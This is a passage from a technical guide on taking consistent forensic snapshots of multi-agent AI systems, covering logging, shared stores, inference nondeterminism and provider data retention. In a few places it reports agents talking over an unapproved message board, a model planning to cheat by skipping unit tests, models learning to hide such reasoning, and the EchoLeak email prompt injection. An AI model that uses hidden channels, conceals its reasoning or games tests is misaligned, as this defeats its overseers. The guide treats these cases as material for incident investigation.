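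A snapshot isn't complete until its slowest participant has finished recording. If scaffolds wait for call boundaries, the delays can add up, because each scaffold sends its own markers only after recording. Suppose a marker passes from a coordinator to a worker and then to the worker's sub-agent, and each has just begun a ten-minute call when it arrives. The sub-agent then records half an hour after the coordinator received the first marker, and investigators can learn little from the snapshot about any particular minute. A stuck call makes the delay longer. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Background mode requests stuck in 'in_progress' for 30+ minutes*, describes this happening to calls that normally took two or three minutes.

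A large group of agents is likely to have a slow call under way at any time. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents that share resources, mentions a product that runs up to a hundred agents on one job and notes that agents may run for hours or days.

### Shared files, databases and message boards

Agents can also influence each other through a shared file, database or message board. Suppose the planner records its state and sends the buyer a marker, then writes "supplier approved" in a shared file. The buyer reads the file before the marker arrives, pays the supplier and then records its state. The buyer's record now reflects an approval that the planner had not yet written when it recorded its own state. A search for orphan messages does not detect this inconsistency, because the agents exchanged no message about the approval.

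Cheriton and Skeen, in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (1993), describe a factory where two copies of a control program share a database. One handles a request to start processing a batch, and the other handles a later request to stop. The database applies the changes in the right order, but the programs' announcements reach another computer in the opposite order, so that computer treats the batch as still being processed. The messaging software can't correct this because the two requests are linked through the database.

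Cheriton and Skeen argued against messaging software that promises to preserve causal order, but their objection also applies to snapshots that track only messages. They consider it very difficult to guarantee that a system has no hidden channels through which information travels outside those messages. MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013) goes further in its summary and says that hidden channels almost always exist.

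For a shared store that the operator knows about, the solution is to treat it as another participant. Every read and write then becomes an exchange of messages with the store. A database won't follow snapshot rules by itself, so the operator has to route all access through software that does. With Lai and Yang's colours, the example would run as follows:

1. The planner records its state and turns red.
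2. It writes "supplier approved", and the write request carries the red bit.
3. The store's software saves the contents as they are, turns red and then applies the write.
4. The buyer, still white, reads the file. The store's answer is red, so the buyer's scaffold records its state before it passes the text to the model.

The buyer's record now ends before it learned of the approval, so it fits the planner's.

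Cheriton and Skeen proposed attaching version numbers to the records in the database. If the store gives each write a new version number and logs who made it, and each scaffold logs the version it read, an investigator can match reads to writes. For example, the buyer's log might show that it read version 7, and the store's log might show that the planner wrote that version. A cut that includes this read must also include the write. The logs should also cover deletions and reads that found nothing, since an agent may act because a file is missing.

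Some systems reduce the problem by giving each agent its own copy of the shared data and merging the copies after all agents finish, as *CoAgent* describes. Until the merge, the agents cannot influence each other through the shared data.

### Agents that act on outdated values

A consistent snapshot can still mislead if it shows what a store contained but not what each agent had read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, describes a flight-booking agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting the reservation. While the model is generating, another agent changes the date to 21 June at the user's request. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June. Every part of the system has worked as designed, but an investigator who sees only the 21 June date in the store may conclude that the agent disregarded it.

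In Khan's model, a log records for each operation the values the agent read and wrote, when it did so, and which tools were available at the start and at the end. Times are positions in the log, so the model needs no clocks. An operation *i* shows *stale generation* if another agent's operation *j* wrote a different value to something that *i* had read, and

read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*.

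Khan's catalogue contains five such anomalies, each of which can lead an investigator to blame the wrong thing:

| Anomaly | What happens | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A value changes while the model is working from the old one | The agent ignored the new value |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears after the agent has chosen it | The agent made up the tool |
| Causal cascade | The system undoes an operation but keeps another that relied on it | The agent made up its input |
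| Tool-effect reordering | Effects occur in a different order from the one the agent intended | The agent planned the steps badly |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from copies of one store | One agent misreported the value |

Khan proved by computer that the software for detecting the first four anomalies matches its formal specifications. Tool-effect reordering also occurred in tests of LangGraph's unmodified tool-running component. Khan reproduced a related fault, the silent loss of one update to shared data, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

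In a pilot study, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o ran three tasks for 100 sessions each. Stale generation occurred in 100% of sessions in which an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, 35% of those in which three agents handled a support ticket, and 1% of those in which an executor followed a planner. These rates reflect the design of the tasks. The editor and reviewer, for instance, both had to read the document before either could change it. Khan does not present the rates as estimates for real deployments.

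Two further tests by Khan show when stale generation arises. The first ran six scenarios, built on common templates, 100 times each. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the other 500. The second used a public collection of multi-agent runs. Khan's software could parse only 600 of the collection's 1,242 traces, and stale generation occurred in none of them, but few of the runs had agents reading and changing shared data in the way it requires. Investigators should therefore look for stale reads mainly where agents can change shared data at the same time.

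A stale read does not always affect the outcome. Khan gave agents from the pilot the current value in place of the outdated one and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33, but the editor's changed in none of 100. An investigator who finds a stale read therefore still has to show that it affected the outcome.

Software can prevent stale generation by locking data while an agent uses it, or by rejecting a write if the data it was based on has changed. In the worst case, locking raised the cost of a session to 1.6 times normal with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rejecting outdated writes increased token use by about 8% in one task, and by more when agents often competed for the same data. Both methods change what the agents do, so an operator can't turn them on just to take a snapshot. Logging which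 version each agent read is less intrusive and lets the investigator identify when an agent worked from outdated data.

### Agents that start or end during a snapshot

Chandy and Lamport assume a fixed set of processes, but agents often create sub-agents for part of a task. Suppose A records its state and then starts a sub-agent, D, which sends B a message that arrives before A's marker. D has received no marker, so it has no indication that a snapshot is under way. B's record would then include a message from an agent that, according to A's record, did not yet exist.

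Lai and Yang's colours can solve this if the scaffold treats starting an agent as sending it a message, so that D starts with A's colour. If A is red, D starts red, so the snapshot leaves D out and B records its state before accepting D's message. If A is still white, D starts white and has to record its own state. A's record should list the sub-agents it has started so the investigator knows whose records to expect.

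If an agent ends before recording its state and its counter is lost, the initiator's sum can be wrong. For example, if the agent had sent three messages and received one, the sum is two too low, and the initiator may declare the snapshot complete before the last copies have arrived. Messages sent to the agent after it has ended can instead keep the initiator waiting, because no process receives them and forwards copies. The software that manages the agents should therefore save each agent's final state and counter, and hand over any messages it could not deliver.

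### Payments and other outside effects

The snapshot does not include the bank that receives the buyer's payment order. The buyer's record may show that the buyer has not sent the order, has sent it but received no answer, or has received a confirmation. In the second case, the record does not show whether the bank paid, so the investigator has to ask the bank. A unique reference number in each order lets the investigator match the buyer's record to the bank's.

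Khan's model separates changes to the shared store from external effects such as emails and payments. Software can discard an agent's planned changes to the store, but it can't undo an email or payment already sent. An investigator may therefore find that an operation was cancelled but its payment went through.

Restarting agents from a snapshot is also risky because it can repeat their effects on outside systems. *Safe to Resume?* reports that resuming a LangGraph workflow from a checkpoint repeats the model and tool calls that came after the checkpoint. If one of those calls made a payment, resuming could send the money again. Investigators should restart copies of the agents only in an environment without access to outside services.

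### Channels missing from the list

All of these repairs require someone to identify the channels first. Agents can find other channels, for example by editing a public web page or leaving files in a shared download folder. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents used a message board that nobody had approved. A person who copies one agent's answer into another agent's prompt is also a channel.

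Babaoğlu and Marzullo restrict reasoning from causal order to closed systems, in which all communication stays inside the computing system. An operator can come close to a closed system by blocking network access except through monitored software and by giving agents separate storage. If an agent's output contains information that was in no recorded input, that is a reason to search for an unlisted channel, although the model may instead have known the information from training or guessed it.

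The test for a consistent cut can't by itself detect a channel missing from the investigator's list. If the planner passes an instruction to the buyer through a web page that nobody monitors, every recorded message can still have both a sender and a receiver, and the cut passes. The cut is consistent only with respect to the listed channels. An expert who describes a snapshot as consistent should therefore attach the list and explain how the operator or investigator checked for unlisted channels.

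## What counts as the state of one agent

Chandy and Lamport's algorithm requires each participant to record, in a single step, everything it would need to continue from that moment (premise 1). An ordinary program's state is its memory and open files, but an agent's state is spread over several pieces of software, including a neural network that performs billions of calculations for every word it produces.

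### Six layers

| Layer | Contents | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Context text | System prompt, requests, messages, tool results and earlier replies | Log the exact input of each model call |
| Scaffold and long-term memory | Queues, pending calls, timers, approvals, notes, databases | Save the variables and files |
| Tool sandbox | Files, running programs, browser sessions | Take a container snapshot |
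| Model weights | The numbers that training fixed | Log the version and hash, and keep a copy |
| Sampling settings and random state | The rules and random numbers that select each word | Log them with each call |
| Activations and their cache | The numbers the model computes from its input | Recompute them, or copy them from the processor's memory |

The recorded context has to be the text the model received, after any shortening by the scaffold. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold did not show it all the error messages in the terminal. An investigator with only the terminal's full output would assume that the model had ignored messages it never received. The system prompt also needs a version history. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations.

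The sandbox is the separate environment where the agent's tools run. Programs there may keep running while the scaffold saves its own variables, so the scaffold has to pause them to record everything in one step. A container snapshot also covers deletions because, as Stoyanov and colleagues explain, the container's file system leaves a marker wherever a program deletes a file that came with the original image.

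Weights do not change while the agent works, so a snapshot only has to record which weights the agent used. The operator must still keep a copy of them for as long as investigators might need it.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a step called sampling, the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token with a random number generator. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token and needs no random number.

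### The case for leaving out the activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, for each token. The serving software stores some of them, called keys and values, in the KV cache because the model reuses them for every later token. In most current language models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Anyone with the same weights and tokens can therefore recompute the cache, and servers routinely do this after discarding a cache to free memory.

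Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, base a design for an assistant's long-term memory on this fact. They keep the raw text of each session as the permanent record and use the cache only to save time, so the assistant can lose it safely. They also list what has to match for a restored cache to be identical to a recomputed one "under ideal arithmetic": the complete sequence of earlier tokens, the weights, the numbering and encoding of positions, the rules for which tokens can use which others, and the cache's original number format.

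Real machines round the results of arithmetic, so the weights, input tokens, settings and random state are not always enough to determine every activation and every word of the reply. An investigator therefore cannot safely ignore the last layer in the table, or count on being able to regenerate a lost reply.

### Why identical requests diverge

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240.

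A model's reply to the same prompt can change because other people sent requests at the same moment. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software on the graphics processor (GPU) divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. Varying replies are commonly attributed to the unpredictable order in which the GPU's many cores finish, but Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that this is not the main cause. A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice normally gets the same numbers both times.

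To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After a split, the replies can differ more and more, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

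To fix this, the lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with its normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

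On a shared server, deterministic output may also slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), the server instead mostly keeps its normal kernels and controls batch shape with padding and scheduling.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the GPUs change replies, and that small early differences can lead a reasoning model to a different line of thought. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their parts, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that which parts a token goes through can depend on the other requests in the batch. An agent can diverge further, because a different tool call returns different information.

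### A stricter test

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for a whole serving system with a fixed configuration, which includes the weights, the number formats and every hardware and software detail that affects the values. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial random state get identical scores, bit for bit, and identical tokens at every output position that both reach.

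They tested this definition on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs with deterministic modes. They varied the batch, how the server split long prompts, whether it read a given text or generated it, and whether it reused cached text. They then counted how many of 784 pairs of score lists matched exactly. Where a deterministic mode has two figures, they tested it with two attention kernels.

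| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mismatch does not always change the text, since slightly different scores often rank the same token highest. But the Gemma results show that an investigator cannot rely on a setting named "deterministic" without testing it on the model being investigated.

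Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, Vosti, which fixes the kernels in advance. They proved by computer, under stated assumptions, that batching and caching do not change its scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. But Vosti runs on a single GPU, does not support mixture-of-experts models, and is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof's guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the hardware, the compiler or the number format.

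### Carrying on and repeating

These results mean that an ordinary server cannot be relied on to regenerate a lost reply. Premise 1 still holds, because a snapshot only has to contain a state from which the agent could continue, even if it then acts differently. The proof of the reachability theorem reorders events that took place and never reruns a process. If an operator restores an agent from its text and its next reply differs from the original, the restored state can still be correct, because the original agent might have given that reply on a busier server.

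Between model calls, an agent's recorded state can therefore leave out the activations. If the snapshot is taken during a call and the operator runs the model, the record should also include the tokens produced so far and the current state of the random number generator. The server can then read those tokens back in and continue.

The activations behind a recorded reply are also easier to recover than a lost reply. An investigator can feed the model the recorded input and reply together, so that rounding differences cannot change the text. The recomputed activations will usually be close to the originals but not identical. In Qin and colleagues' tests of vLLM's default mode on Llama, the scores from reading a text matched those from generating it at only 53 of 384 positions, though even a difference in the last digit counted as a mismatch.

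Some newer models complicate the recomputation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which each layer gives special attention to a window of recent tokens. To rebuild that part of the cache exactly, the server would have to reprocess as many windows of tokens as the model has layers. The server instead reprocesses only one window, which DeepSeek found has a negligible effect on quality. The exact numbers the model computes therefore depend on whether the server discarded and rebuilt the cache during the session, which a transcript does not show.

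### The price of saving the cache

An operator who wants the original numbers could save the cache. For each token, it contains one key and one value for every layer and every key-value head, which is a part of the layer with its own keys and values. A model with 80 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per key or value and 2 bytes per number needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

One agent's KV cache takes up about 33 GB at 100,000 tokens, so a single snapshot of ten such agents needs about 330 GB. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports 41.9 GB for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens, which is about the same amount per token.

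Kfir and Kfir estimate that an assistant handling 30,000 tokens a day produces about 49 MB of text a year, while its caches take up between 0.34 and 3.6 TB, depending on the model. At the upper end, the cache is more than 70,000 times as large as the text.

Recent designs have reduced the difference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2% of the size of a common eight-head design's with a million-token context. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the part of the cache that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 MB for 100,000 tokens. An operator could easily store that with every snapshot.

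Even a cache that is easy to save is of limited use as evidence. Nobody can read it directly, and it works only with the same weights and compatible software. It also omits most of the activations that researchers study to understand a model. For example, the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, has 8,192 numbers per token in Llama 3 70B. Saving it at all 80 layers would take about 1.3 MB per token, four times as much as the cache.

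### Copying the memory of a graphics processor

A more general approach is to copy the whole program that runs the model, including its GPU memory. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documents the functions for this, which work only on Linux. They lock the program so that it can't give the GPU new work, copy the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory, and later restore the GPU's memory and unlock the program. If the program is restored on a different GPU, that GPU must have the same type of chip as the original.

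These functions do not save the part of the program that runs on the CPU. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combines them with CRIU, a tool that saves running Linux programs. CRIUgpu first locks the GPU and waits, by default up to 10 seconds, for work in progress to finish. It then suspends the rest of the program and saves both parts together. Locking the GPU alone can alter what the investigator wants to preserve, because some programs, including the model-running software Ollama, restart GPU tasks that stop responding.

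The result preserves the weights, the cache, any other data in GPU memory, the program's own memory, and its threads and open files. In one test, saving a job that was training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 GPU took 77 seconds, and the job was paused for about 51 of them. A program that answers requests uses memory differently, so saving it may take more or less time. A pause that long could make other agents' calls time out, which premise 4 is meant to rule out. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size of repeated checkpoints by 86.6% and their delay by 43.8% by saving only changes.

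An investigator would need a copy of a model server in the middle of its work, with its cache and network connections. Tools for everyday use have a different purpose. NVIDIA built Dynamo Snapshot, for example, to help companies start new model servers quickly. It saves a server after the model loads but before the first request arrives, and it deliberately leaves out the still unused cache, which reduced the file for one small model from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB. It also takes the snapshot before the server connects to the rest of the system, because it cannot capture active network connections.

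Large models often run on many GPUs, and support for snapshotting them across GPUs is still limited. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* lists single-GPU snapshots as supported for vLLM and SGLang, snapshots of several GPUs in one machine as "highly experimental" for vLLM, and snapshots across machines as work in progress. According to a reply in the forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, GPU checkpoints don't work with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

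A server's GPU memory may also contain requests from many unrelated users. For most incidents, a GPU checkpoint adds little to what an investigator can learn from the text and the weights. It is worth taking when the server itself is under suspicion, for example when someone may have tampered with the weights in memory.

### What it was given, what it computed and why it acted

Suppose the buying agent has paid the supplier 18,000 euros and an investigator has the agent's full record. The investigator may want three different things from that record.

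The exact input of the model call is a complete record of what the agent was given. It shows whether the model had the planner's instruction when it ordered the payment.

The recorded reply shows what the model produced. If the server also logged the probability of each token, the investigator can see whether the order to pay was nearly certain or had likely alternatives. Otherwise, the investigator can recompute approximate probabilities from the recorded text and the model's weights. The same calculation can help check that the server ran the intended model. *DiFR* notes that an exact comparison is possible only when the software and hardware match, so checks of real deployments must allow for small differences.

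Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is sometimes very informative about why an agent acted, but it is not always a reliable explanation. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning openly contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. They also cite Baker and colleagues' 2025 finding that models can learn to hide such behaviour if their developers penalise them for reasoning about it.

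Reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Rates for newer models may differ. An investigator who finds the planner's instruction in the buyer's reasoning has a good lead, but the instruction may have affected the buyer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

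A more direct test is to run the call many times from the recorded input, with and without the instruction. If the buyer orders the payment in 96 of 100 runs with the instruction and in 3 of 100 without it, the instruction made the difference, whatever the reasoning contains. The investigator needs many runs because sampling and batching make replies vary. The test shows that a piece of text mattered, but not how the model used it.

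Activations could help explain an agent's output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these internal numbers represent and how they lead to the output. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, leaving out the process that the activations revealed.

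The method is far from ready for use in investigations. The researchers reported that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also did not explain why a model attends to one earlier part of its input rather than another, which is often what an investigator most wants to know. An expert could use the method to form a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis by changing the input. Nobody can yet read an agent's motive from its activations, so an operator who keeps the text and the weights has little reason to save all the activations too.

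### A minimum record for one agent

| Item | Questions it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact input of every model call, including the system prompt and list of tools | What did the agent know when it acted? Had the scaffold left anything out? |
| Every reply in full, with reasoning text and tool calls | What did the agent decide, and what reasons did it give? |
| Model version and hash, sampling settings, random state, and details of the serving software and hardware | Which model acted? How closely can an expert repeat the calculation? |
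| Scaffold version and variables, with queued messages, pending calls, timers and approvals | What was still pending? Had a person approved the action? |
| Long-term memory, with the time and source of each entry | Where did the agent get information from earlier sessions? |
| Tool results and a snapshot of the sandbox | What did the agent's tools return, and what did they change? |
| An identifier for every message sent and received, and the agent's vector clock | Which records of other agents fit with this one? |

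Most of this takes little space to store. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up less than half a megabyte at Kfir and Kfir's ratio of text to tokens. An agent may make hundreds of calls with nearly the same input, so the scaffold can save space by storing only what each call adds. When a conversation becomes too long, many scaffolds replace its older part with a summary. The record then has to contain both the original text and the summary, because from then on the model works from the summary instead of the text it replaced.

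The sandbox usually takes up the most space, but an operator can save it less often than the text if the log contains every tool call and result. Token probabilities are also useful where the server provides them. An operator who runs the model can record every item in the table. If another company hosts the model, that company controls access to details of the weights and server, and may withhold the reasoning text.

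## Models hosted by another company

The marker algorithm needs every participant to follow the protocol (premise 3). A company can add the protocol to its own scaffolds, but not to a model that another company runs. The provider's servers will not send markers, log messages in transit or provide their state. How much this matters depends on what the servers store between calls.

### A function or a silent participant

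If the servers remember nothing, an investigator can treat the model as a function:

reply = *f*(request, settings, model version, chance)

The hosted model is treated here as a function of the request and chance. Chance includes the random numbers used in sampling and the rounding differences that can make identical requests produce different replies. A function has no state between calls, so a snapshot taken between calls has no model state to record. For a snapshot taken during a call, the scaffold records the request as pending. A snapshot therefore needs only the scaffold's log of requests and replies to cover the model, and premise 3 does not apply to the provider.

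If the provider's servers keep state that affects later replies, the provider is a participant that sends no markers. If the marker algorithm includes it, the snapshot never finishes, because the scaffolds keep waiting for the provider's markers. Without the provider, the snapshot can finish, but it lacks the provider's state and may also be inconsistent.

Suppose the planner and the buyer share a conversation stored on the provider's servers. The planner records its state, then adds an instruction to pay the supplier 18,000 euros. The buyer's scaffold sends the model the conversation's identifier and the words "carry out the next step". The model replies with an order to pay, and the buyer then records its state. Neither record contains the instruction that caused the order and, as with a shared file, a search for orphan messages finds nothing.

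A snapshot can safely omit some provider-side state. For example, OpenAI may hold an encrypted KV cache for up to 24 hours, but a server can recompute it from the text.

### Features that give the provider a state

| Feature | What the provider holds | What the customer's log may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Earlier messages, under an identifier | The text that the model received |
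| Agents run by the provider | The session's transcript | Steps between the request and the final answer |
| Server-side tools | Files and programs in a container | What the files contained when the agent acted |
| Background jobs | A reply that nobody has collected | Whether a reply exists |
| General model names | The version each name currently refers to | Which version replied |

Stored conversations are convenient because the scaffold sends only the new message and a reference to the earlier ones. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes message threads that hold the conversation, the system prompt and the list of tools in memory only. The servers delete a thread within an hour of its last use. Anthropic's memory tool instead stores an agent's notes in the customer's own environment, where the customer can copy them.

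With server-side tools, OpenAI's servers can also send the model's tool calls directly to a tool server that a third party runs. That company then keeps or deletes the data under its own policy.

Even if a scaffold sends the whole conversation each time and logs its requests accurately, the model may receive a shorter input because the hosting company removes some of the earlier reasoning. Anthropic, which develops Claude, filters the reasoning from earlier turns before it reaches the model, under rules that differ between models. OpenAI leaves out earlier reasoning if the customer has switched to a different family of models.

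A general model name such as "gpt-5.1" can also refer to different versions over time. OpenAI warns that behaviour may change between versions and recommends naming a fixed one. But fixed versions are also temporary. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. A provider may also withdraw a model because of an incident, as happened after the one in July 2026. An investigator who starts late may therefore be unable to run the model involved, even if they know exactly which version it was.

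A customer can avoid most of these problems by sending the full conversation with every call, running tools through its own scaffold, keeping memory in its own files and specifying a fixed model version. Resending the conversation doesn't necessarily raise the token charge, because OpenAI bills all the earlier input again even when the scaffold sends only a reference to it.

### Reasoning the customer cannot read

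The model's reasoning is the most important thing that providers withhold. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers never receive the raw text, but can request a summary written by a different model. Newer Claude models return no readable reasoning by default, so an operator who wants summaries as evidence has to turn them on before an incident. Anthropic also encrypts some passages for safety reasons and returns them without a summary.

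OpenAI's interface does not return the reasoning text either. It offers optional summaries, but these can fail. JD42 reported on OpenAI's user forum that the "concise" summary setting had stopped producing any text (*'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*).

A summary is weaker evidence than the reasoning itself, which is already an unreliable account of why a model acted. If the planner's instruction is missing from the buyer's summary, it may have been missing from the reasoning too, or the summarising model may have dropped it. The number of reasoning tokens, which both companies count for billing, shows only how much reasoning there was.

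Customers often receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Anthropic attaches one to each block of reasoning so that the scaffold can send it back with the next request. OpenAI does the same by default when it does not store the response. An operator should keep these copies even though it can't read them. If the provider keeps nothing, they may be the only surviving record of the reasoning, and an authority could ask the provider to decrypt them. When OpenAI stores the response, the customer may have no copy of its own, and the reasoning may disappear when the stored response expires.

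Encryption also interferes with one of the best tests of why an agent acted, which is to run the same call many times with and without a suspicious instruction. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the servers check that each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages as before. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and to newer accounts on several other models. Deleting the suspicious instruction therefore causes an error if it came before a block of reasoning.

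The investigator can let the servers drop the affected reasoning, but then the runs without the instruction also lack that reasoning. For a fair comparison, the investigator has to drop it from the runs with the instruction too. On the newest models, the servers also ignore reasoning from an unlinked account, so an outside expert may have to run the test from the operator's account.

### How long providers keep records

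The main retention periods at the end of 2026 were:

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and replies | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; stored responses for at least 30 days by default | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; for others, not kept by default |
| The same under a zero-retention contract | Not kept | Not kept, but the contract does not normally cover Fable and Mythos models |
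| Stored conversations and sessions of provider-run agents | Until deleted | Agent sessions until deleted |
| Batch jobs | Until deleted | 29 days |
| Containers for running code | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| Content that may break the rules | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to two years |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for data retention for Fable and Mythos models on every platform, but temporarily exempts some customers. Anthropic's pages do not fully agree about the default for its other models. *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* mentions organisations that already keep data for 30 days, so customers should check their own settings and contracts.

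A cloud company that resells the model may hold the records instead. In June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share retained data with the model's provider before they could use Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's December documentation, data retained on Amazon's Bedrock service stay in AWS's environment. An investigator should ask both companies for the records.

If the provider keeps stored responses for only a short time, half of a cut can be lost. Suppose the buyer made its payment on 1 September, using a stored response that contained the planner's instruction, and the company discovers the payment on 5 October. The buyer's log still contains the order to pay and the stored response's identifier, but the provider may have deleted the response itself on 1 October. The remaining record looks like an orphan, and the investigator could again conclude that the model made up the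 instruction.

The investigator therefore has to distinguish a message that nobody sent from one whose record has expired. The identifier helps because it shows that a response was once stored. A slow compromise that goes unnoticed for six months would outlast almost every fixed period in the table.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider's half of the record is missing from the start unless a feature outside the contract stored it. Turning retention on after an incident can't recover it. One of the first steps in an investigation should therefore be to ask every provider to preserve what it still has, and to export stored conversations before anyone deletes them.

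### A double payment across three companies

Suppose one company deploys the buying agent, a second hosts its model and a third runs the payment tool. The second company's servers call the tool directly.

1. The buyer's scaffold asks the model to pay an invoice for 18,000 euros.
2. The model orders the payment. The provider's server passes the order to the payment company, which pays.
3. The connection to the scaffold breaks before the model's reply arrives.
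4. The scaffold assumes that the request was lost and sends it again.
5. The model orders the payment a second time, the payment company pays again, and this time the reply arrives.

| Company | Its record alone | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Two requests, one reply and one confirmed payment | The payment company paid twice by mistake |
| Model provider | Two requests, two orders and two confirmations, unless it keeps no content | The customer wanted two payments |
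| Payment company | Two valid orders from the provider's servers | The customer owed two payments |

Every record is accurate, but none explains the incident. Comparing times would help only if the three companies' clocks agreed closely enough. The amount and the sending server may not identify the order, because the payment company may have received many orders for the same amount from the same servers.

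Shared identifiers would solve this. The scaffold could give both requests the same task number but different request numbers. If the provider copied these numbers into its orders and the payment company logged them, an investigator could trace each payment to its request and see from the matching task numbers that the second payment came from a retry. The payment company could also have refused the second order because it had already carried out one with the same task number.

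The investigator can also work out the happened-before order of events from the matched messages, without clocks, and check whether the three companies' records form a consistent cut. The companies only have to pass on a few numbers and keep them, and don't need to run a snapshot algorithm together.

Parts of this exist. OpenAI lets customers attach their own identifier to a request, which its support staff can use to check whether and when the request arrived. In the example, this would show that the first request was not lost, but it would not connect that request to a payment. Anthropic is testing exporting traces, which record the steps of a request, in the open OpenTelemetry format. The customer chooses where to send the traces and therefore how long to keep them.

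Identifiers can't restore deleted text, and they depend on honest logging. Each company in the example has a record that points to somebody else's mistake, and little reason to look for evidence against itself. A message is stronger evidence if both its sender and its receiver logged it, because one company can't remove it from both records.

### What Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what companies should include in an incident report and what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Reports would contain the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers would keep much more:

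- **Activity logs:** complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters, with timestamps and identifiers for the user, the session and the component.
- **System documentation:** training methods, evaluations and a log of changes to each model version and its scaffold.
- **Tool records:** every attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

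Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a fixed initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. For agents that handle money or use people's accounts, the initial period would be longer. They accept zero-retention contracts but suggest strict limits on who can have one, because a full investigation may be impossible without the logs.

In serious cases, an investigator may also need access to the model itself, in the same version and running on the same software as at the time of the incident. Developers could provide this access on their own premises or through a special interface, so that the weights never leave the company.

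EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need such records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices described the attack but not the intermediate prompts or the model's reasoning, so Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

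Their list covers most of what a consistent cut requires, but it only includes identifiers within one company's system. To trace the double payment, each company would also need to pass an identifier on to the next.

### The EU AI Act

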